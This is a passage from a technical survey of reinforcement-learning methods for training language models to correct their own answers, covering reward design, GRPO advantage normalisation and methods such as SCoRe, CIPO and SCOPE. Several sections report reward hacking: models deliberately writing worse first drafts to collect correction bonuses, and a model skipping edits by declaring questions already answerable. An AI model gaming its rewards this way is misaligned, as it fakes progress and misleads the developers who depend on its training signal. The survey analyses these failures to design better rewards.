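| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The basic STaR training examples contained no correct drafts, and the resulting model turned even more correct drafts into wrong answers than the untrained model did. Adding correct drafts to the examples prevented most of these errors but halved the number of successful corrections. After the same addition, the Pair-SFT model never changed a wrong answer to a correct one or a correct answer to a wrong one. Models trained with either method often returned the draft unedited.

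Reinforcement learning on the model's own drafts removes the mismatch, but Kumar and colleagues found that it does not prevent copying. When they rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases. They explain that the model can earn the same reward on the training questions by learning to correct its first answer or by learning to write the best first answer it can and repeat it. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the copying to the model not being told whether its first attempt was right.

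SCoRe counters this with two training stages. The first maximises

E[ r₂ − β · KL(first answers) ]

where KL measures how far the model's distribution of first answers has moved from the original model's, and β is large. Since the first answers have to stay much as they were, the model can raise its reward only by writing better second answers. The second stage trains both answers and maximises

E[ r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) ]

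with a weaker KL penalty on each. The last term is the improvement bonus. It adds α when the model corrects a wrong draft, subtracts α when it spoils a right one, and is zero when correctness does not change. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1.

SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points between the first and second answers to a gain of 4.4. Most of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The right-to-wrong rate fell from 30% to about 2%, while the wrong-to-right rate rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on first answers alone reached 61.8% with a single answer, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answer.

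The gain was larger for code. On HumanEval, a model trained with SCoRe on a different set of programming problems improved its accuracy from 52.4% on the first answer to 64.6% on the second. Without this training, the model went from 53.7% to 56.7%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the first stage, final accuracy on MATH fell from 64.4% to 61.4%, and without the bonus it fell to 62.6%. The second difference is nine problems out of 500, which is weak evidence that the bonus helps. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage lowered accuracy the most, to 58.4%.

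SCoRe does not work on every model. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that its first stage made training collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the Qwen model's wrong second answers, 93% were nearly identical to its first answers, compared with 32% for a Gemini model. Cho and colleagues suggest that when the two answers are so alike, a penalty that keeps the first answer from changing also keeps the second from changing. Training became stable when they removed this penalty or fine-tuned the model beforehand to write second answers that differed from its first ones.

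Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe, using α = 10, and tested whether the models could judge an argument against their answer. Gemini-3.8-flash wrote the arguments. When the draft was right and the argument supported a wrong answer, the SCoRe version of Qwen3-8B kept the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 31% for the untrained model. Learning to leave right drafts alone after a neutral instruction evidently did not prepare it for mistaken critiques, which a corrector may receive when paired with a critic.

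### Rewards for the four transitions

A round can turn a wrong draft right, keep a right one right, leave a wrong one wrong, or turn a right one wrong. The table shows the value of five rewards for each transition and the failure each reward encourages. Row three is SCoRe's reward for the second answer with α = 2. Row four follows *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (2026), which adds a term that applies only when a wrong answer becomes right.

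| Reward | Wrong to right | Right to right | Wrong to wrong | Right to wrong | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness, r₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Copying |
| Improvement, r₂ − r₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Weak first drafts, if the drafter is also trained |
| Correctness plus improvement bonus | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Weak first drafts, if the drafter is also trained |
| Correctness plus 1 for a repair | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Needless rewriting |
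| Correctness minus 1 for spoiling | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Trivial edits |

A corrector rewarded for final correctness can learn to copy every draft unchanged. Suppose that early in training it receives 80 right drafts and 20 wrong ones, and that rewriting them all would repair 30% of the wrong ones and spoil 10% of the right ones. It would gain six right answers and lose eight, so copying every draft would get a higher reward. Copying is the best policy for a corrector with so little skill, but a corrector that always copies never discovers the better corrections it could have learned from.

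Adding an extra point for each repair doubles the value of the six gains, which makes rewriting worth 12 − 8 = 4 points more than copying, even though rewriting lowers accuracy. An extra penalty for spoiling doubles the eight losses. Training then favors a corrector that makes only changes that cannot affect the answer, such as rewording a sentence. The improvement bonus triples both gains and losses, so it does not change which policy is better for a given set of drafts.

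The bonus does change the incentive for the model that writes the drafts. Suppose training credits the draft with the reward of the whole trajectory, and write that reward as r₂ − c·r₁. Let w be the wrong-to-right rate and s the right-to-wrong rate. A right draft leads to an average reward of 1 − s − c, and a wrong draft leads to w. Writing a wrong draft on purpose therefore pays whenever

w + s > 1 − c

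If the reward is improvement alone, c is 1, and wrong drafts earn more than correct ones as soon as the model can correct anything. A reward of correctness plus the bonus is proportional to r₂ − [α/(1 + α)]·r₁, so the limit on w + s is 1/(1 + α), or one third when α = 2. Adding r₁ to the total, as SCoRe does in its second stage, doubles the limit. The incentive to write wrong drafts disappears if training credits each answer only with its own reward.

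Cho and colleagues tested both extremes with a reward of r₂ − r₁ plus a fraction γ of r₁. With γ = 0, which rewards only improvement, the model often deliberately wrote worse first programs. With γ = 1, which rewards only the final program, it did not learn to correct. They chose γ = 0.5, equivalent to c = 0.5, and their trained Qwen model had a wrong-to-right rate of 20% and a right-to-wrong rate of 4%, well below the limit of 50%. Its accuracy on the MBPP programming benchmark rose from 45.0% on the first program to 54.2% on the second. Abbasloo and Cheng also report that models weakened their first answers to earn a reward for correction.

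### When the improvement bonus cancels

GRPO often removes the differences between these rewards. In the usual procedure for a separate corrector, every correction in a group answers the same question and starts from the same draft. The draft's reward r₁ is then a constant within the group. With the improvement bonus, the reward for a correction is

R = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 + α)·r₂ − α·r₁

If m is the group mean of r₂, the group mean of R is (1 + α)·m − α·r₁. Subtracting it gives

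R − mean(R) = (1 + α)(r₂ − m)

and r₁ has gone. The standard deviation of R is also 1 + α times that of r₂, so dividing by it removes the remaining factor:

A = (r₂ − m) / standard deviation of r₂

This is exactly the advantage from rewarding final correctness. The table shows this for eight corrections, two of which are right, with α = 2.

| | Draft was wrong | Draft was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right correction | 3 | 1 |
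| Reward for a wrong correction | 0 | −2 |
| Group mean | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Advantage of a right correction | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of a wrong correction | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The result holds for all five rewards in the earlier table. With one shared draft, only two of the four transitions can occur in a group, and all five rewards are higher for a right correction than for a wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of that difference, so even a penalty of 100 for making a right draft wrong would leave the advantages the same, apart from the tiny constant that some software adds to the denominator.

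*SetGRPO* (2026) describes the general property that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the normalised rewards unchanged. The same cancellation would affect methods outside correction. For example, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying right-or-wrong rewards by a larger factor on harder prompts, but GRPO's division would remove that factor.

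A developer using this setup who wants a more careful corrector should therefore include more training prompts with drafts that are already correct. Raising the penalty for making those drafts wrong will have no effect.

*DeepRefine* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to edit a knowledge base, a store of facts that a second language model consults to answer questions. The original knowledge base serves as the draft. For each training question, the second model, which stays fixed, answers once from the original and once from each of 16 edited versions. The reward for each edited version is the F1 score of its answer minus that of the original answer, where F1 measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the same original score is subtracted for all 16 versions, the subtraction cancels when their rewards are compared with each other.

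All 16 edits share the same original score, so subtracting it doesn't change the advantages, even though F1 is a graded score. Huang and colleagues do not compare their reward with plain F1, but the two would produce the same training. Reinforcement learning raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 score from 35.5 to 36.7, which is evidence for the training but not for the subtraction. The difference between the edited and original scores is still worth recording, because its average shows whether the edits help.

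Early in training, the DeepRefine model learned to declare more questions answerable from the existing knowledge base, which let it skip the edits. Huang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking to avoid negative rewards. Plain F1 would have created the same incentive, because it also scores an unchanged knowledge base higher than a damaged one.

### When the extra terms matter

The cancellation occurs only when the trajectories in a group share a draft. Suppose instead that eight trajectories for one question each have their own draft: one goes from wrong to right, three stay right, three stay wrong, and one goes from right to wrong. If only final correctness counts, the four that end right have an advantage of +1 and the other four have −1. With the bonus and α = 2, the advantages are as follows.

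| Transition | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 3 | +1.89 |
| Right to right | 3 | 1 | +0.38 |
| Wrong to wrong | 3 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Right to wrong | 1 | −2 | −1.89 |

The bonus now makes the two trajectories that changed the outcome count five times as much as the others. This was the situation in SCoRe, which samples a new draft for each trajectory and also uses REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning method that does not divide by the standard deviation.

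The same thing happens to a separate corrector if the developer groups corrections by question, so that corrections of different drafts share a baseline. Rewarding final correctness then credits the corrector for copying a draft that happened to be right. Rewarding improvement fixes this. In the example, the advantages become +2 for the repair, −2 for the spoiled draft and 0 for the rest. Grouping corrections by draft also fixes it and is simpler.

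Varying drafts are also risky when every correction in a group is wrong. Suppose seven drafts were wrong and one was right. Final correctness is the same for all eight trajectories, so it gives no signal, but the bonus gives the trajectory with the right draft an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38. If these advantages also apply to the drafts, training makes the only right draft less likely. Reducing α doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a similar effect in language-model agents, where a small extra reward can dominate the advantages when all the attempts in a group fail.

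Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these problems in *MM-ReCoder*. Their model is given a picture of a chart and writes a program to reproduce it. It then receives the chart its program drew, or the error message, and revises the program. They compared training on varying drafts with training on one draft per group, freshly sampled from the current model. In some runs they added 0.1 to the reward whenever the second program scored higher than the first, and in some of those they also added half of the first program's score. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, but the rewards were on a scale from 0 to 1.

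| Drafts within a group | Extra reward terms | First program | Second program | Charts improved | Programs repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying | None | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Varying | Bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Varying | Bonus and first score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared | None | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared, then varying | None | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |
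| Shared, then varying | Bonus and first score | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8% | 81.1% |

With the bonus alone, the model learned to write extremely poor first programs. Its second programs were as good as before, so it got the bonus almost every time without losing any other reward. Adding the first program's score to the reward stopped this, but the model went back to copying. Tang and colleagues say it copied because it was bad at correction to begin with, so changing a working program lowered its expected reward.

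Training on shared drafts first reduced copying the most. Following this with training on varying drafts, with only the second program rewarded, gave the best final score. The best alternative, a model trained on varying drafts with both extra terms, scored only one point lower, reaching 85.0 with its first program. In a separate comparison that also used a judge model's score in the reward, a version trained to write only one program scored 84.3, while the self-correcting version scored 84.8 after one correction.

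The reward terms also matter when the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. With a shared draft, two right corrections out of eight and α = 2, the improvement bonus changes the advantages from +0.75 and −0.25 to +2.25 and −0.75. The bonus triples the advantages in every group, so its effect is much like raising the learning rate. A penalty of 1 for turning a right draft wrong is more useful, because it doubles the advantages only in groups that start from a right draft.

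With graded rewards, subtracting a shared draft's score still has no effect, as in DeepRefine, but adding a bonus for crossing a threshold does. Suppose a draft program passes five of its ten tests, and four corrections pass four, six, eight and ten. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, with or without subtracting the draft's score. Adding 0.5 to the reward of any correction that beats the draft changes them to −1.63, +0.06, +0.54 and +1.03. Training now slightly favours the correction that passed six tests, which it previously discouraged. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) uses a reward with several such thresholds. It rewards gains and penalises declines and lack of progress, except when the answer already has the highest possible score.

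A graded reward may work better than an all-or-nothing one. Cho and colleagues compared rewarding the share of tests passed with rewarding only programs that passed them all. On MBPP, both versions scored 45.0% before correction, but afterward the graded version reached 54.2% and the all-or-nothing version 51.2%. On HumanEval, the graded version finished at 32.3% and the other at 27.4%, but both gained three points from correction, so the graded version's lead came entirely from better first programs.

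Even when penalties affect training, they may only replace one kind of error with another. Abbasloo and Cheng train a model to answer, argue against its own answer, judge the argument and then answer again. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a right answer. It also loses 0.5 if its first answer was wrong and it fails to adopt the right answer supplied by the argument. These penalties do not cancel, because each trajectory in a GRPO group has its own first answer.

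Abbasloo and Cheng tested models on 327 questions with arguments from 17 sources, giving every model the untrained model's first answers. The trained Qwen3-8B ended up right in 89.4% of cases where the first answer was right and the argument wrong, and in 58.3% of cases where only the argument was right. Raising the second penalty to 2 changed these figures to 84.1% and 64.8%. Their average rose only slightly, from 73.8% to 74.5%, while the untrained model averaged 68.7%.

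## What can be learned from wrong answers

When every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the rewards produce no update, even if some answers went wrong only in the last line. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests that having the model revise its failed answers could recover some of the lost signal. Revision is one of four ways training can use a wrong answer.

| Use of the wrong answer | What supplies the signal | When the signal vanishes |
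|---|---|---|
| As a draft to correct | The answer key, which marks several corrections of it | All the corrections fail, or all succeed |
| As the worse half of a comparison | A better answer to the same prompt | No answer scores better than another |
| As a source of sound early steps | A critic that finds the first error, and a model that can finish the answer | The first step is wrong, or no continuation succeeds |
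| As evidence of a near miss | Differences in how often corrections of each draft succeed | All drafts are equally easy or hard to correct |

Training can use a wrong answer in several ways, such as 33 + 20 − 6 = 49 for the earlier question about numbers divisible by 3 or by 5. If the answer is used as a draft, it goes into the corrector's prompt, and training rewards corrections that reach 47. If it is compared with a right answer, training makes the entire wrong answer less likely. A method that reuses early steps keeps the three correct counts and replaces only the sum. Wrong answers also differ in how easy they are to correct. 49 is probably easier to correct than 33 + 20 = 53, because a wrong sum is easier to fix than a forgotten overlap. Some methods use this difference directly. MALT, for example, labels a draft by how often its corrections succeed, so it can label a wrong draft as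 good.

### Correcting a near miss

Suppose a model solves a hard question in 2% of fresh attempts, meaning answers written without a draft. The probability that all eight attempts in a group are wrong is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Now suppose one of the wrong answers is a near miss, and 30% of attempts to correct it succeed. The probability that eight attempts to correct it all fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

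| What the prompt contains | Success rate | All eight wrong | Both outcomes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 2% | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| The question and a near miss | 30% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| The question and a misleading draft | 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

Correcting the near miss also improves the groups that do give a signal. With fresh attempts, 93% of those groups contain exactly one right answer. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that updates from such groups are noisy, because a single response is the only example of what leads to success. With corrections of the near miss, the average group has between two and three right answers.

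In Bay and Yearick's formula, a group's training weight is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. For groups of eight, the standard deviation averages about 0.05 for the fresh attempts and 0.41 for the corrections. GRPO therefore gives near misses more weight than hopeless drafts without anyone having to label them, although it never compares the two directly.

Correction can also require fewer samples. Discarding groups whose attempts all get the same reward and trying again, as DAPO does, would take about 54 fresh attempts for each useful group. Correcting a near miss would take fewer than 17 samples, made up of eight fresh attempts to find it and an average of 8.5 corrections. But this assumes that the developer knows which wrong answer is the near miss. If only one in eight is, and correcting any of the other seven succeeds just 2% of the time, then correcting a randomly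 chosen answer produces a useful group only 25% of the time.

Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds and q the chance that a correction of a particular draft succeeds. On a hard question, the draft adds to the signal only if q is greater than p. In the table's last row, q is smaller than p, and more groups give no signal than when there is no draft.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with untrained models, wrong drafts usually failed this condition, but a model that succeeds 2% of the time can lose at most two percentage points of accuracy. Only measuring both rates on the training questions can show whether the condition holds.

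On questions that a model nearly always solves, a draft has to make success less likely. At a 98% success rate, 85% of groups of eight answers are all right and, like groups that are all wrong, provide no training signal. If the success rate fell to 70%, 94% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) applies this idea by starting the model from the opening of a failed answer, so that it has to recover from a poor start.

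Even a strong training signal from corrections teaches the model only to correct drafts. That is enough for a separate corrector, but a developer who wants better first answers also needs the skill to transfer to prompts without a draft. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### Imitating a wrong answer or conditioning on it

Training on wrong answers can mean two quite different things. Write y⁻ for a wrong answer to question x, and y⁺ for a right correction. A model that imitates the wrong answer learns to increase

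log π( y⁻ | x )

while a model that conditions on it learns to increase

log π( y⁺ | x, y⁻ )

In the second case the wrong answer is part of the prompt, and the update does not make the model more likely to write it.

In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described an early method called RISE. They had a model make several attempts at a question, then followed each failed attempt with a better answer, taken either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 samples of the model's own. They fine-tuned the model on these sequences, giving higher-scoring answers more weight, and repeated the process.

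Models trained on good answers that followed failed attempts were more accurate after five attempts than models trained on good answers that directly followed the question. After two iterations, Llama2-7B reached 55.0% on GSM8K with a majority vote over five successive attempts, compared with 51.0% for a vote over five independent ones. But when Qu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, adding the incorrect ones lowered first-answer accuracy from 27.4% to 25.7%.

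A later experiment gives stronger evidence against imitation. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), RRV, Dineen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on its own solutions to GSM8K questions before applying GRPO. They prompted it to solve each question using several approaches, such as working backwards or splitting the problem into parts. When the fine-tuning data had 16 approaches per question and only right answers, the final model solved 48.1% of questions on six maths benchmarks at least once in 64 tries, compared with 44.2% for GRPO alone.

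They then repeated the procedure with solutions that followed the same approaches but ended in wrong answers. After GRPO, these models scored lower on all six benchmarks than models trained with GRPO alone, and adding more approaches did not help. Imitating the wrong solutions in full did more harm than good, even if some of their reasoning was sound.

The result is evidence against learning from reasoning regardless of whether its final answer is right, but not against correction itself, because the model was trained to imitate the wrong solutions and never given them as drafts to correct. GSM8K is fairly easy, so choosing only failed solutions may have selected unusually bad reasoning. Imitating near misses on harder questions might do less damage, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would help.

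### CIPO

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, added correction to ordinary GRPO training. Their method, CIPO (Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization), trains one model on two streams of prompts at once. In the base stream, the model answers 128 questions eight times each. In the correction stream, it receives another 128 prompts, each containing a question and one of its recent answers, and writes eight new answers to each. The prompt states that the correctness of the earlier answer is unknown. The earlier answers come from the previous training step, so the software can sample both streams in parallel.

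The replay ratio is the share of drafts that are already correct. It starts at 30% and can move between 20% and 80%. A correction earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with a further penalty of 1 for replacing a correct draft with a wrong answer. After each step, the software averages the rewards earned on correct drafts, and it raises the ratio if this average is below 0.8 or has fallen since the previous step.

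CIPO takes its drafts first from questions that the model answered correctly in three to six of its eight attempts, and uses questions with no right answers only when there are too few of these. CIPO is therefore not mainly a test of the 2% case. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups are silent, so getting a training signal from them can't explain much of any improvement. Ren, Lou and colleagues argue that CIPO also distinguishes near misses from hopeless errors, which GRPO penalises equally.

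The CIPO researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on about 40,000 maths problems and tested its first answers on six maths benchmarks. CIPO samples twice as many answers per step as their basic GRPO setup, so they also tested GRPO in separate runs with twice as many questions per step and twice as many answers per question.

| Training | Responses per step | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.82% |
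| GRPO | 1,024 | 59.83% |
| GRPO, twice the questions | 2,048 | 59.66% |
| GRPO, twice the answers per question | 2,048 | 61.10% |
| CIPO | 2,048 | 64.38% |

CIPO beats basic GRPO by 4.55 points, and by 3.28 points in the fairer comparison with the best GRPO run that sampled as many responses as CIPO. PRIME, which estimates rewards for parts of an answer, scored 62.88%, 1.5 points below CIPO. PRIME's score comes from its best checkpoint because its training was unstable. Much of CIPO's lead over GRPO comes from the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, where CIPO scored 44.9% and the three GRPO runs scored between 33.4% and 37.4%.

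CIPO also made the model better at correction. On the maths part of CriticBench, which tests whether models can critique and correct answers, accuracy was 67.6% before training, 70.7% after GRPO and 75.4% after CIPO. Neither method improved corrections on commonsense questions. For an 8-billion-parameter code model, average accuracy at repairing faulty programs was 60.8% before training, 62.5% after GRPO and 65.0% after CIPO.

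Removing parts of the method gave these averages on the six maths benchmarks.

| Version of CIPO | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 64.38% |
| No preference for questions of medium difficulty | 60.98% |
| Drafts stored at the start of training | 60.47% |
| Fixed mix of half right and half wrong drafts | 60.19% |
| No penalty for spoiling right drafts | 57.41% |

The lower score with stored drafts fits what Kumar and colleagues found. More surprisingly, every reduced version of CIPO scored below the 61.10% that GRPO reached with the same number of responses, so removing any one part eliminated CIPO's entire advantage. The parts may depend strongly on each other, or scores may vary considerably between training runs. Ren, Lou and colleagues report only one score per version, with no measure of variation across runs. Until someone repeats the experiment, anyone adopting CIPO should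 expect a smaller gain than reported.

### A penalty that should cancel

Removing the penalty caused the largest loss, leaving the model 2.4 points below basic GRPO. This is surprising because all eight corrections in a group share one draft and CIPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, so the penalty should cancel.

The penalty can still have an effect through the replay ratio, because the software uses the penalised rewards to adjust it. If s is the right-to-wrong rate, the average reward for corrections of right drafts is 1 − s without the penalty and 1 − 2s with it. The target of 0.8 therefore corresponds to spoiling 20% of right drafts without the penalty, but only 10% with it.

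The published update rule shows how much this could matter. It multiplies the ratio at each step by

1 + 0.8(0.8 − R) + 0.3·max(0, R′ − R) + 0.05·min(c, 3)

where R is the latest average reward, R′ is the one before, and c counts the consecutive steps on which the average has missed the target. Suppose the model steadily spoils 15% of right drafts. Without the penalty, R is 0.85, and the ratio falls by 4% per step until it reaches its minimum of 20% after about ten steps. With the penalty, R is 0.70. The ratio then rises by 13% on the first step and faster after that, reaching its maximum of 80% in six steps. The same model would train mostly on wrong drafts in one case and mostly on right drafts in the other.

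This could explain part of the result, but it may not explain all of it. The benchmarks test first answers, with no draft in the prompt, and it is unclear why a different mix of drafts would change those scores by seven points. The software may also differ from the published formula. If it left out the division by the standard deviation, the penalty would not cancel. Removing the penalty from the reward while keeping it in the ratio's update rule would separate these explanations. Without that test, the experiment is weak evidence for penalising spoiled drafts and somewhat better evidence for monitoring the number of right drafts in the training data.

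### Learning from a stronger model's failures

CIPO uses the model's own mistakes, whereas in *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used those of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They collected 69,000 of its failed answers to maths problems and trained smaller models to find the errors and solve the problems.

They measure a draft's value by the difference q − p, which they call the reflection gain. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on hard problems, wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 gave the largest gain, and it grew as training went on. Qwen's own wrong answers helped only a little, and those from a weaker model made Qwen less accurate than a fresh attempt. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to different problems also lowered accuracy, which rules out the extra text as the cause of the gain.

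Bi and colleagues then altered the failed answers. Both the sound opening and the part containing the error contributed to the gain, while shuffling the text or showing only the final answer reduced accuracy below that of a fresh attempt. The final-answer result also suggests that the gain did not come from right answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong because of their format. If it had, showing the final answer alone should have helped, because it would have given the solution away.

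During training, ReflectRL puts attempts made with the failed answer and fresh attempts made without it into the same GRPO group. The share made with the failed answer gradually falls to zero, since the finished model must work without it. Mixing the two kinds changes the training signal from the fresh attempts. Continuing the invented example, suppose four of eight attempts are given a near miss and succeed 30% of the time, while the other four are fresh and succeed 2% of the time. About 78% of groups then contain both right and wrong answers. In such a group, a failed fresh attempt is compared with at least one right answer and gets a negative advantage, whereas in a group of only fresh attempts it would usually get zero.

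*FC-SWE* (2026) also compares first attempts with later ones, but on software engineering tasks. When a change to a program fails its tests, the method resets the code and starts a new attempt, with the failed change and the test feedback in the prompt. It then compares all attempts at the same task together.

ReflectRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average first-answer accuracy on six maths benchmarks to 42.4%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO. More than half of this difference came from one benchmark, Minerva, where GRPO scored 19.1% and ReflectRL 37.5%. That GRPO score is suspiciously low. In another study, the same base model reached 36.0% on Minerva after ordinary reinforcement learning, though with different training data. The average gain on the other five benchmarks was 2.9 points, which is probably a better estimate of the method's benefit.

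Failures by a stronger model give the most training signal, but a corrector has to repair its own generator's drafts, and training on another model's drafts may not prepare it for that. ReflectRL doesn't have this problem because it aims only to improve first answers. Someone training a corrector could start with the stronger model's failures and move to the generator's own drafts once the corrector can fix those often enough.

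### Keeping the sound steps

If a nearly correct answer is valuable partly for its opening, a program can keep the opening and have a model replace the rest. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Recycling Failures* with a method called SCOPE.

1. The model in training writes a group of answers to a question, and the answer key marks them.
2. A process reward model, a critic that scores each step of an answer, reads the failed ones. SCOPE keeps each answer's steps up to the first that scores 0.5 or lower.
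3. SCOPE picks the failed answer with the largest share of sound steps and text, and marks down answers of unusual length.
4. DeepSeek-R1 continues from the last sound step.
5. The repaired answer replaces the failed one, and the software recomputes the rewards and advantages.

When all eight answers in a group are wrong, successfully repairing one gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. The update makes the model's own early steps in the repaired answer more likely, whereas without the repair they would have produced no update. The model's part of the answer is trained with GRPO, and the part written by DeepSeek-R1 is learned by imitation, with a weight that depends on the advantage.

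SCOPE skips groups with fewer than two failed answers. If only one of eight answers has failed, repairing it would leave no wrong answer to compare with the right ones, and that comparison is already useful.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on the same six benchmarks as in the ReflectRL experiments.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with step scores as the reward | 37.7% |
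| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 39.2% |
| Replacing whole answers | 43.4% |
| SCOPE, with Qwen2.5-32B writing the repairs | 44.6% |
| SCOPE, with DeepSeek-R1 writing the repairs | 46.6% |

The process reward model was useful for finding the first error, but using its scores as rewards gave worse results than using the answer key alone. The scores listed for replacing whole answers are identical to those that Ren, Zhang and colleagues report for LUFFY, a separate method that also learns from another model's answers, so the 3.2-point difference may come from something other than keeping the early steps.

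Much of the training signal also comes from the stronger model, which provides the steps that finish the problem. The experiments do not test having the smaller model correct its own answers. A developer without a stronger model could still keep the correct steps and sample several continuations from the smaller model itself, but this helps only if some of them succeed.

### Rewarding answers that are less bad

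Graded rewards can also provide a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. If the wrong answers have different scores, the better ones receive positive advantages. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that this can reinforce wrong answers.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to rate two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. A verdict in favour of the right answer earned 1 or 0.5, depending on how confident it was. A mildly wrong verdict or a tie earned −1, and a confidently wrong verdict earned −2. If a group has three verdicts at −1 and five at −2, the mean is −1.625, and GRPO gives the first three an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. Three right verdicts and five wrong ones would get the same advantages, so once GRPO has normalised the rewards, the update reinforces the three verdicts at −1 as strongly as it would right ones. In a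 batch from early in training, 18% of all responses were failures with a positive advantage.

CoRPO stops this by changing what GRPO subtracts from each reward. In place of the group mean, it subtracts

max( threshold, group mean )

where the threshold is the lowest reward that counts as correct, set to 0 in these experiments. In the example, the three milder failures now get −1 and the other five −2, before any division by the standard deviation. The group still produces an update, but it only pushes the model away from what it did and can't show it a right answer. That may be enough to be useful. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in which penalising wrong answers alone was highly effective.

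CoRPO's own results are mixed. The table gives average accuracy over 16 tries.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Code | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the kind of task it was trained on and slightly better on the other kind, in one case by only 0.2 points. Garg and colleagues emphasise the better transfer. A developer who knows what kind of task the model will work on may reasonably prefer GRPO.

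The danger depends on what the graded score measures. The share of tests passed, which Cho and colleagues rewarded, is fairly safe, because a program that passes nine tests out of ten is usually real progress towards one that passes them all. Rewarding lower confidence in a wrong verdict is riskier, because the verdict is still wrong and making it more likely doesn't lead to the right one. Before using a graded reward for a corrector, it is worth checking whether higher-scoring failures are easier to correct in another round.

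### When corrections fail too

A very weak model may produce no near misses, and then neither fresh attempts nor corrections give a signal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* when they trained four sizes of Qwen3.5 on programming tasks. For the smallest, a 2-billion-parameter model, every attempt was wrong in 98% of groups. For the largest, every attempt was wrong in only 13% of groups, but every attempt was right in another 28%, so 41% of its groups still gave no signal.

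One method trains the model to predict its own mistakes. Before attempting a task, the model describes what might go wrong. A copy of the model makes its own prediction after seeing the failed attempt and the reference solution or answer, and training moves the first prediction towards the second. This can be done even when every attempt gets the same reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the smallest model's success rate in training never exceeded 1.6% and ended at 0.0%. Adding the predictions raised it to 60.6% with the same number of attempts.

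The failed attempts may account for only part of the improvement, because the copy also sees the solution or answer. Showing the copy the solution or answer without the failed attempt would measure how much the attempt adds.

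## Training critics and dividing credit among several models

A developer who cannot train the generator could train a critic instead of a corrector. The generator then serves as the corrector by revising its own draft in response to the critic's comment, so the critic can affect the answer only through that comment.

An answer key can't mark a comment directly, so training scores the revision that follows it. The critic learns to maximise

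E[ r(y) ], with c ~ pθ( · | x, y₀) and y ~ p₀( · | x, y₀, c)

where c is the comment on draft y₀, pθ is the critic and p₀ is the fixed model that revises.

In *RL4F*, Akyürek et al. (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter critic to comment on the outputs of GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. They first fine-tuned the critic on example critiques, then trained it with PPO. For summaries and plans of everyday actions, the reward measured how many words the revision shared with a reference text. For alphabetical sorting, it measured how close the revised list was to the correctly sorted one.

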